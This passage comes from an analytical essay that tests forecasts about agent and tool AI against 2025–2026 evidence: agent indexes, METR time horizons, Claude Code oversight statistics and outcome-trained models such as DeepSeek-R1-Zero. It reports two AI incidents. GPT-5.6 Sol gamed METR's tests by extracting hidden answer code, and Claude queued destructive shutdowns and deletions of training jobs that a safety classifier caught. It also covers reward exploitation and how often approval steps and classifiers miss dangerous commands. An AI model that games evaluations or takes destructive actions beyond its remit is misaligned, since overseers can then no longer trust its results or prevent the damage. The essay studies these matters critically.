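Products could also miss the list for reasons unrelated to agency. Each had to be prominent, for example by coming from a developer worth at least $1 billion, as well as open to the public, usable with little set-up, and able to handle general tasks. Staufer and colleagues left out GitHub Copilot because it is only for coding, but included Anthropic's Claude Code because people can use it for other work. They sometimes merged a company's related products into one entry, and don't break down why the other 65 candidates dropped out. The previous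 edition listed 67 systems under broader criteria, so the fall to 30 doesn't show that there were fewer agents.

The Index also shows why one verdict per product can be too coarse. It grades autonomy by the user's role, from directing the work at level 1 to only watching it at level 5. Ordinary chat in ChatGPT is at level 1, while the "deep research" function in the same kind of product can run at levels 3 to 5. The software company HubSpot lets customers build what it calls Breeze agents. These ask for approval by default, but they can work in the background without it when a change in a database triggers them. A scorer who defines an agent as something that acts without approval would have to check each customer's settings.

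Sellers publish little that would help an outsider check their claims. The AI Agent Index used public documents, websites and demonstrations and ran no experiments, so it depended partly on the companies' own descriptions. The researchers found no public information for 135 of 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact. Companies published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 products. According to the index's *Further Details*, only four of the 13 most autonomous products came with any safety evaluation of the product as an agent. The researchers sent the companies draft entries to correct and received substantive comments on four of the 30 products.

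### What the label is evidence of

Agent washing is some evidence for Gwern's claim that people will prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse, even when the product behind the label is a script. Sellers have a reason to rename a chatbot only if they expect customers to prefer a product that does the work over one that advises them. The invoice company chose the name because it thought customers wanted a product that would chase invoices for them.

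This evidence is limited, because buyers may also be following a fashion or want to tell shareholders that they have agents. Even buyers who want to delegate may not be satisfied with the result. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 47 per cent of respondents reported scaling chatbots across their organisations, against about 20 per cent for AI agents. Supporters of Gwern can fairly answer that chatbots had a head start and that large firms are catching up on agents quickly. Customers who already have both options would provide a much better test of Gwern's forecast than product labels do. HubSpot's customers, for example, can keep the approval step or, for some tasks, do without it, so the test would be the share who drop it after a few months of use.

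## Does a language model run in a loop with tools count as an agent?

Under this definition, a scorer can judge a system by how it works, regardless of how it is marketed. If the model chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one, the system is an agent. Coding products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex easily qualify. But knowing that a system runs in a loop doesn't settle whether it works well or whether people let it act unchecked, which the forecasters also disagreed about.

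### One pass through the loop

Suppose the owner of an online shop types, "The website is showing yesterday's prices. Find out why and fix it." The scaffold combines this request with the developer's standing instructions and a list of tools that gives each tool's name, purpose and inputs. One tool might read a file and another might run a command.

The model continues this text. It may write a few sentences of reasoning and then a short block in a fixed format that names the file-reading tool and the log of last night's update. Nothing has happened outside the text yet. The scaffold finds the block, checks that the tool exists and that the inputs make sense, may ask the owner for permission, and then reads the file.

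According to the log, the update stopped because the disk was full. The scaffold adds this result to the text and sends everything to the model again, because the model keeps no memory between calls. Next the model might output a command to list the largest files, and then one to delete some old backups. The loop ends when the model's output doesn't name a tool, or when the scaffold reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

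No programmer wrote a rule telling the system to check the disk when prices are out of date. The model chose to do that based on what it had read, and unless the scaffold requires the owner's approval, the backups may be deleted before the owner finds out.

### Where to draw the line

*Building effective agents*, published by Anthropic in December 2024 and written by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, distinguishes workflows, which follow a path that a developer coded in advance, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. Many products call a model several times without letting it choose the path, so they are workflows. For example, a program might have a model sort customers' messages into refunds, technical problems and general questions. The model makes a choice, but the program is still a workflow because the developer has already written what happens in each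 case.

A workflow can contain a loop. In one of Schluntz and Zhang's examples, one call to a model translates a literary text, a second call criticises the translation, and the program repeats the two. The model receives feedback on its work, but it can't choose to look up the author's other books instead. The definition therefore requires the model to choose the next action as well as receive results.

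Schluntz and Zhang advised developers to find the simplest design that works, which "might mean not building agentic systems at all". They warned that agents cost more and can compound their errors. In late 2024 their company, which sold the models, thought a single well-prepared call to a model was enough for many jobs. Gwern's forecast allows for this, since he expected people to prefer agents unless the agents were considerably worse.

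Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, prefer a scale to a single cutoff, and grade systems by how much of the program's flow the model controls. The examples and the last column below apply their levels to the loop definition.

| Level | What the model controls | Example | Loop with tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | A program prints the model's summary of an email | No |
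| Router | Which prepared branch the program takes | A program sends a complaint to the refunds branch | No |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs | A chatbot looks up one order number | No, if it stops there |
| Multi-step agent | Whether to continue and what to do next | A program tries one restaurant after another | Yes |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which the system then runs | A program writes and runs its own repair script | Yes, if the model sees the result and can act again |

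A scorer who needs a yes-or-no answer would have to draw the line between the tool call and the multi-step agent. Drawing it one level lower would count a chatbot that checks the weather as an agent, while one level higher would exclude the program that searches for a table.

Even with the cutoff in the right place, the scale doesn't measure whether a person approves the system's actions. Claude Code writes and runs new code, so it belongs at the top level, "fully autonomous", even when the user approves every command. The AI Agent Index measures this separately, with levels for the user's role. Anyone scoring Gwern's economic forecast needs both measurements.

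### Auto-GPT

Auto-GPT shows that running a language model in a loop with tools can guarantee very little. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released it at the end of March 2023, about a week before Ben_West asked his question on the Effective Altruism Forum. A user typed in a few goals, and the program repeatedly prompted GPT-4 for a plan and a next command. It could search the web, write files and run code. By default the user had to authorise each command, but a "continuous" mode ran commands without authorisation.

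It closely resembled the "master" program Tallinn had described to Karnofsky in 2011, and it was about as easy to write as Tallinn expected. It mostly failed at the jobs people gave it. Users found that it repeated searches, lost track of the goal, and spent money on GPT-4 calls without finishing the job.

Auto-GPT still fully meets the loop definition, which doesn't require success. It fits the other senses of "agent" much less well. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to improve GPT-4's answers but, as far as outsiders know, hadn't trained it to finish long tasks with tools. The goals were text the user had typed, and the program often drifted away from them, which is some evidence, though not strong evidence, that nothing inside the model kept it working toward them.

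The failure shows that a loop adds little if the model inside can't recover from mistakes. Addison could reasonably call the systems of April 2023 "extremely non-agentic" even though thousands of people were then running one in a loop. The failure doesn't refute Tallinn, who was talking about running a superhuman tool in a loop.

### How well loops work now

METR, the nonprofit formerly called ARC Evals, runs models in a loop and measures how hard a task they can finish. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that a model completes half the time.

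METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a test built on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task, inside a scaffold that supplies tools and manages the loop, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the average human time.

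The curve gives a model's chance of success as 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. With a horizon of two hours and *b* equal to 1, a model would have an 80 per cent chance of success on a half-hour task and a 20 per cent chance on an eight-hour one.

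In the original paper, models such as OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of nearly five hours. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it also posted a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

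METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), came out on 20 November and adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information and writes that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand, so they deserve less confidence than METR's earlier ones.

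The models did much worse on tasks where success depended on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR warns against several readings of its chart. A five-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone, and models usually finish much faster. The human times come from people new to the project, who take longer than someone who knows it well. METR's tasks are also "cleaner" than most paid work. Models are also more uneven than the average shows. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed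 at another third, and varied on the rest.

Cheating has made the results harder to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR said the model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how it treated such runs. The trend may be more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error in those human times, about as large as the differences between the people METR timed, could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

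Agents look less capable when measured on companies' own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

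In these results, agents have an even chance of success on tasks that take people roughly two hours, far less than a working week. Part of the gap is probably due to how long the timed people took. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, notes that a specialist may do METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, which would cut a 40-hour task to four hours. Naam thinks the gap is much bigger at a stricter standard of 80 per cent success. He estimates that agents meet it only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, about 30 to 40 times shorter than extrapolations from METR's data. His OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

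Loops have improved since Auto-GPT, even by the lower estimates. A scorer who wants "agent" to mean a loop that works still has to specify the kind of task and the success rate, because a system that completes half of its two-hour tasks may be very useful to a programmer but too unreliable for an airline.

### Do people stay in the loop?

In METR's tests, models work with no person stepping in, so the results show what loops can do unattended. They don't show whether people leave loops unattended, and Karnofsky's forecast that people would first make sure a tool was safe depends on that.

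Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some of the best evidence. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. HubSpot's customers could provide a similar test. But people who reach 750 sessions are probably keener than those who give up, so the rise may partly reflect who stayed.

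Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with about 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between a user's instruction and the model's stop. Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from approving each step to watching and stepping in. It could also mean that experienced users attempt harder jobs, which go wrong more often.

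Most turns gave people little to supervise, since the median lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1 per cent of turns grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then got somewhat shorter. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

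Anthropic also had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls from customers who build their own software on its models. About 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for the most complex. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because Claude sometimes wrongly detected a person, but they also miss any review that customers might do later, where Anthropic can't see it. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible. Much of this autonomy therefore involved actions that people could undo, which fits Karnofsky's forecast better than autonomy over dangerous actions would.

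These data count a person's involvement but don't show whether the person is paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented, which suggests they think harder about the direction of the work than about each command.

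Anthropic also commissioned an experiment on attention. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one request for permission with a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Still, the rate declined within sessions, as Gwern expected of people who check a machine's answers.

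In auto mode, Anthropic's alternative, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky), rather than the user, checks each action. It blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans since 14 August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps. Willison (2026) agreed that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that it would still miss 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about deliberate attacks.

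Karnofsky's supporters can say that Anthropic removed the approval step only after months of testing, as he predicted. But many users hadn't waited for the tests. Anthropic reports that 25 per cent of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off altogether. Some of those users may work in sealed-off environments where mistakes do little harm. Others probably just find the requests annoying. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) gives the reason Gwern expected, that human oversight "becomes the bottleneck" once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

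OpenAI's researchers have reached that point. Citing OpenAI's data, the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, up from 0.5. That gives each researcher about 46 hours of agent activity to follow each day. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once.

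People at OpenAI and Anthropic have largely stopped approving individual steps, but they still choose what to work on. OpenAI writes that humans remain central to its research. When METR examined Anthropic's research between August and October 2026, Anthropic staff told it that progress came mainly from people working with AI help rather than from fully autonomous contributions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

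### How much AI use runs in loops?

Anthropic's study can't show how much use comes from loops and how much from single answers. It sampled tool calls, which excluded questions the model answered without a tool. Anthropic also has no reliable way to link customers' separate requests into sessions, so it can't tell whether a tool call stood alone or was part of a long job. Long jobs count for more in the sample because they contain more calls. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

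A share of revenue would measure something different from a share of users. At OpenAI's list prices, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. If ordinary customers differ as much, loops could bring in most of the revenue from a few heavy users while most people still ask a chatbot one question at a time. Someone scoring Gwern's forecast would have to decide beforehand whether to measure "prefer" by people, tasks or money.

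### Is a loop only a tool called repeatedly?

Karnofsky and Gwern were forecasting what whole systems would do and who would decide on their actions, so the loop and tools have to be considered along with the model. Someone could object that the loop adds nothing new, because the model still only turns text into text on every call and the rest is ordinary code. That is a good reason not to call the weights an agent in this sense, but it doesn't rule out calling the whole system one.

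When the shop owner asks a chatbot ten questions, she reads each answer and decides how to act on it before asking the next. In an unattended loop, the scaffold carries out each answer, and nobody reviews the actions between steps. The objection is much stronger if she reads and approves every command, because she then decides which of the system's proposals to carry out. If she clicks "approve" without reading, the system behaves as an agent even though it is set up as a tool.

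The hardest cases to classify are those in which a person reviews the finished work. Anthropic describes engineers at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, who leave agents running overnight and review the code in the morning. Since a person decides whether to use the code, Karnofsky could call this a tool that took a long time to prepare its report. But he allowed a tool only a fixed set of safe, simple actions while preparing it, and an agent that can run nearly any command has no such limit. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of running software and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran, whereas a review the next morning would have been too late to stop them.

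## Does training on outcomes turn a model into the agent that was forecast?

Gwern's claim that agents would also be more intelligent is about how a model learned, not whether it runs in a loop that lets it act. The evidence supports at least a weak version of this claim. Training on outcomes makes models answer hard questions correctly far more often than they did when they had only learned to predict. But a model trained this way can still do nothing except answer questions, and it is then still a tool by Karnofsky's definition.

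### Two training objectives

Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to make the training text as probable as possible. It maximises the average of log *p*(*y*), where *y* is a text from the data and *p*(*y*) is the probability the model gives it. Outcome training maximises the average of *r*(*y*), where *y* is now an answer the model has written and *r*(*y*) is the reward, say 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

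In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten. If 20 per cent of the answers in a model's data are right and the rest say ten cents, prediction training maximises 0.2 log *p* + 0.8 log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gives the right answer. This peaks at about −0.50 when *p* = 0.2 and has dropped to −1.86 by *p* = 0.9. So prediction training keeps the model near 20 per cent and penalises it for being right more often than the people it learned from.

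If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward is *p*, the probability of a right answer, so outcome training pushes *p* towards 100 per cent. One common method, GRPO, has the model answer the same question several times. If two answers out of ten are right, the average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each right answer a score of +2 and each wrong one −0.5. It then adjusts the weights to make right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. If all ten answers are wrong, they all score zero, and the model learns nothing from that question.

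Prediction limits a model slightly less than the example suggests. The model may answer "five cents" more often when the preceding text reads like a maths teacher's, but only to the extent that maths teachers in the data do better.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the first open demonstration of how far outcome training alone could take a large model. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company started from a base model and skipped supervised fine-tuning, the usual next stage, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. DeepSeek trained the new model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on problems in mathematics, coding and logic. The model was rewarded for a correct final answer and for setting out its reasoning and answer in the required format, but no reward depended on how it reasoned. In each of the 10,400 training steps, it answered 32 questions 16 times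 each.

On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, its average score on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. (The first version of the paper gave 71.0 per cent, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats that figure.) Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7 per cent, well above the average human entrant's.

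R1-Zero's answers also became much longer. It started to check its own work, try other approaches, and use the word "wait" far more often, although it wasn't directly rewarded for length or checking. Gwern's list of useful choices inside a network includes how much to compute, and R1-Zero learned to compute more because doing so got more answers right.

Karnofsky doubted in 2011 that trial and error could produce an AGI, because it seemed to need a perfect simulation of the world. R1-Zero also weakens that reason, since DeepSeek needed only questions whose answers a program could check. Needing checkable answers is still a serious restriction. *DeepSeek-R1* describes writing as a task with no comparably reliable reward, and DeepSeek limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps where it couldn't get a reliable signal.

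The before-and-after scores come from the same starting weights, so they are good evidence that outcome training improved the model. But they don't show that it did so without drawing on what the model had learned in pretraining. DeepSeek says pretrained models have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", and the base model's training data included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as some web pages containing answers by OpenAI's models.

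### Better aim or new ability?

Given the bat-and-ball puzzle 20 times, the first model would answer correctly at least once with probability 1 − 0.8^20, or almost 99 per cent. So one could argue that the model could already solve the puzzle and that outcome training only made it answer correctly more often.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this idea on mathematics, code and visual problems. They compared base models, or in some cases fine-tuned ones, with outcome-trained versions of the same models. Their measure, pass@*k*, counts a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds. In one experiment they trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on 821 competition problems kept out of its training.

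| Stage of training | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became nearly three times as likely to succeed on its first attempt, but with 256 attempts it solved fewer problems than before. The pattern was similar elsewhere. With many attempts at the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23, while its outcome-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a set of coding problems, the untrained model solved all but one of the 20 that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, made models better at finding solutions they could already produce but didn't teach them new ones.

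This is strong evidence about the models tested, which had at most 32 billion weights and went through fairly short training. The fall at 256 attempts is less consistent than the rise at one attempt. After 150 training steps, three of the six methods compared scored above the base model at 256 attempts, though by no more than about five problems out of 821.

Even if we take the result at face value, it weakens Gwern's forecast only a little. A person who doesn't know the answer can't tell which of 256 attempts is right. With the bat and ball, taking the most common of 20 answers would give ten cents, the wrong answer, almost every time. Making many attempts helps only when something can check them easily, as a program's tests can. Yue and colleagues say they chose the measure to find the limits of what a model can do, not how useful it is. Gwern compared how well agents and tools perform,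 and the outcome-trained models did much better on a single attempt.

The result is more of a problem for the analogy with AlphaGo, which found moves it could not have learned from human games. Yue and colleagues suggest that language models might differ because the number of things a model could write is far larger than the number of legal moves in Go. A Go program can therefore learn without human examples, but a language model has to start from what people have written, and nearly everything far from that is nonsense that earns no reward. They thought better exploration, or training in which a model acts repeatedly and learns from the results, might overcome this.

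### What later experiments found

The earliest reply concerned lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) used another model to check the reasoning as well as the answer, and found that a base model often reached correct answers by faulty reasoning. The outcome-trained version reasoned soundly much more consistently. But guessing probably explains only part of Yue's result. Yue and colleagues had read the base model's correct answers to 25 very hard school problems and found sound reasoning for 24 of them. They also saw the same pattern in coding, where a guess would hardly ever pass all the tests.

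A better explanation is that developers train for too long on problems the model can already solve. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, note that training typically samples about eight answers per question. If one of the eight is right, the estimated chance of success is 1/8, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is indistinguishable from 100 per cent. More training on that question can't raise the second figure, but it makes the model repeat the solutions it already produces most often. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through their training data, the first-attempt score on two hard tests rose from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while the 256-attempt score fell from 75.2 to 70.6. When they updated the model only on questions where all eight attempts had failed, it beat the base model at 256 attempts on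 difficult tests. Yue's figures fit this account, since most of the fall came late in training, when the first-attempt score was hardly rising.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, blame supervised fine-tuning instead. They pretrained a model with a billion weights and applied reinforcement learning directly to it at various stages. Its school mathematics scores rose whether it was allowed one attempt or 32. When they put supervised fine-tuning first, reinforcement learning raised the one-attempt score but lowered the 32-attempt score. This is less convincing as an answer to Yue and colleagues, whose mathematics models had also skipped supervised fine-tuning. And 32 attempts may be too few to show the effect, because Yue's base models sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to overtake the models trained with reinforcement learning.

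Two studies trained small models from scratch, so the researchers knew exactly what the models had seen. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained a model on arithmetic problems with two to ten operations. (This is Xiang Yue, not the Yang Yue of the earlier paper.) Reinforcement learning didn't increase the number of problems of that length the model could solve within 128 attempts. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model solved only occasionally, improved that score on longer problems by up to 42 per cent. The researchers call this range the model's "edge of competence". Training on much harder problems gave no such gain, as the puzzle example would predict, because the model had no correct solutions to learn from.

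*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) provides the best evidence that outcome training can build something new. A small model first learned to rewrite strings of letters by simple rules, such as turning "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a". The researchers then gave it problems whose step-by-step solutions were too long for its output limit. The base model failed on the 32 hardest, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After outcome training, the model could solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts because it had learned to merge steps, for instance turning "bae" straight into "a".

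Qwen3-4B, a language model, gave similar results on simplifying logic circuits. At four increasing levels of difficulty, the outcome-trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems out of 40 within 16 attempts, while its starting version rarely solved any within 1,024. The trained model also applied a shortcut it had never seen or needed in training, and did so correctly in seven of nine cases. The output limit made these problems hard, so the model had learned to fit familiar steps into less space, which is still a real gain. Abdulsalam and colleagues say the base model provides the ingredients from which reinforcement learning builds procedures.

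Their experiment also comes close to the comparison needed to test Gwern's claim, between two ways of learning from the same problems. A second copy of the small model learned by prediction, using only its own correct answers. It improved faster at first and then stalled. Some of those answers contained invalid steps, which it copied, whereas reinforcement learning also used the failed answers and so discouraged steps that were common in failures. The second copy isn't a pure predictor, though, because the researchers had filtered its data by outcome, so a scorer could count it as outcome-trained too.

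The question was still disputed in November 2026. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its finding that reinforcement learning only sharpens a model "decisive", based on an experiment that cost about three dollars. The model's 64-attempt score fell from 0.667 to 0.633, equivalent to losing one problem out of thirty. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the same side with a more interesting result, that training changed a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

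Both sides are probably right about different problems. If a model can already solve a problem given many attempts, outcome training mostly makes it reliable, but if it rarely succeeds, the training can combine simple skills into methods the model would hardly ever have produced. Performance improves in both cases, as Gwern forecast. It is harder to tell how much outcome training adds to prediction alone, partly because predictors can learn from outcome-trained models. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. A supporter of Tool AI could cite that model as a success for prediction, although it relied on solutions that DeepSeek-R1 had already found.

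### How much of the training is still prediction?

In his forecast, Barak gave most of the credit to prediction, citing its 99.9 per cent share of GPT-3.5's training computation. DeepSeek published enough detail to estimate that share roughly for R1-Zero. Its base model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. During outcome training, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. If every answer had run to the maximum length, they would have totalled about 210 billion tokens, or 1.4 per cent of the base model's total. Outcome training needs more computation per token, because the model must write each answer before learning from it, but typical answers were far shorter than the maximum. Prediction therefore probably accounted for at least 97 per cent of R1-Zero's training computation.

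Reinforcement learning can take up a much larger share of training computation. According to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a post on Digital Applied's company blog, the coding-software firm Cursor disclosed that it used more computation for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than had been used to pretrain the base model. The report is second-hand, and a firm that trains an existing model intensively for one kind of work may not resemble the largest developers. Digital Applied also claims that the same is now true of the leading laboratories generally, but Cursor's disclosure isn't enough to establish that.

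For those laboratories, outsiders mostly have to estimate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, assumes that chips reach 15 to 35 per cent of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5 to 20 per cent in reinforcement learning. On those assumptions, the same amount of calculation could cost from three quarters as much to seven times as much in reinforcement learning as in pretraining, so reinforcement learning's share of computation may be very different from its share of spending. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* describes the data on scaling reinforcement learning as "thin".

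Reinforcement learning's share of training computation has almost certainly grown since GPT-3.5. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a million-fold increase in pretraining from GPT-1 to GPT-4, followed by a shift to reinforcement learning on top of pretrained models. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, argues that the growth in reinforcement learning can't last. He estimates that it takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from giving a model 100 times as much computation when it answers. If reinforcement learning began with a thousandth of the computation used for pretraining, that increase would bring it to ten times the pretraining amount. Epoch AI replies that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models, which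 Ord's figures come from.

A training stage's share of the computation is a poor measure of how much it contributes to a model's abilities. Training on outcomes raised R1-Zero's score on the AIME from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent with at most a few per cent of the computation. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came from later training alone. If this outside firm's claim is correct, the part of training that Barak treated as a light addition to the predictor produced most of the improvement that customers noticed.

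Yet reinforcement learning depends heavily on what the predictor has already learned. Bansal and colleagues found that adding mathematical text to pretraining increased the later gains from reinforcement learning, while quadrupling the model's size barely did. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, skills didn't transfer to a new type of word problem if pretraining had included almost none of it, but they did if it made up 1 per cent of the data. This fits Gwern's description of reinforcement learning as "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". Barak is right that prediction supplies most of the material, but neither pretraining nor reinforcement learning would get these results alone, so there is no natural way to say how much of the intelligence comes from each.

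### A model that only answers mathematics questions

Yue and colleagues tested some models whose reinforcement learning used only school and competition mathematics problems and rewarded only correct answers. Such a model reads a problem, writes out its reasoning and gives a number. It has no tools and does not receive the results of any action.

The model is plainly an outcome-trained policy. It isn't an agent in the loop sense, and a seller would have little reason to call it one. By Karnofsky's definition it is a Tool AI, because it displays an answer and leaves the user, such as a teacher marking homework, to decide what to do with it.

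The mathematics model learns by reinforcement but doesn't act on its own, which makes it an awkward case for Gwern, whose Agent AIs do both. Counting it as an agent supports his claim about intelligence, but it isn't evidence that people will prefer systems that act. Karnofsky could even welcome it as a better tool, because his 2012 definition doesn't specify how a tool learns.

Gwern could reply that the model does act, because each word it writes affects what it computes next, and outcome training taught it to choose those words well. This is a standard way to describe reinforcement learning, but it is much less than the forecasters had in mind when they argued over whether people would stay in control of what happens in the world. A better reply is that a developer who has built the outcome-trained answerer can easily use the same method to train a model to act in a loop. *DeepSeek-R1*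 reports that R1 couldn't use a search engine or a calculator, but adds that training it to do so would not be hard.

### Does selection for results make an agent?

Gwern and Yudkowsky worried about systems that would pursue results by means nobody had approved. Outcome training gives some grounds for that worry, because it reinforces whatever scores well. DeepSeek used fixed rules to grade R1-Zero's answers to reasoning problems because, in large-scale training, a model tends to learn to exploit a neural network that judges it. In the letter-rewriting experiment, a solution with an invalid step still earned full reward if it was in the right format and ended with the right letter. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests looks like the same problem in a much more capable system, although the tests don't show that training caused it. The worry doesn't depend on the model wanting anything, because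 after enough selection for results, a system will tend to get them, including in ways its developers would have forbidden if they had thought of them.

The opposite view is that the reward belongs to the training process. A separate program calculates the reward and adjusts the weights during training. Afterwards that program is gone, and the model does whatever computation its weights specify. A locksmith may file a key and try it repeatedly until the door opens, but the finished key isn't trying to open anything. Karnofsky argued similarly in 2012 that describing a tool as wanting something is "a category error", because the tool's instructions never tell it to maximise a quantity.

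His argument applies only partly to outcome-trained models. It assumed that programmers could separate calculating the best action from carrying it out, and that they knew what each step did. Developers can still prevent the second step by giving the model no tools, but they didn't write the first and can't simply read the weights to see whether the calculation serves some goal. The key is also a poor comparison because it has one fixed shape, whereas a network that has to succeed at thousands of different tasks might do best by representing a goal and working out how to reach it. We can't tell from the training method alone whether any current model has this kind of internal goal-directedness.

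The second view is more convincing for the mathematics model. Good habits of algebra and checking are enough to explain everything it does, and it has no other way to get a number accepted. The first view becomes more plausible as developers train models on long tasks with tools, where persistence and getting around obstacles earn reward. So a scorer can fairly credit Gwern when outcome training makes a model more capable, but should ask for more evidence before calling that model the kind of agent he and Yudkowsky feared.

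## Do current systems have goals of their own, and how could a scorer tell?

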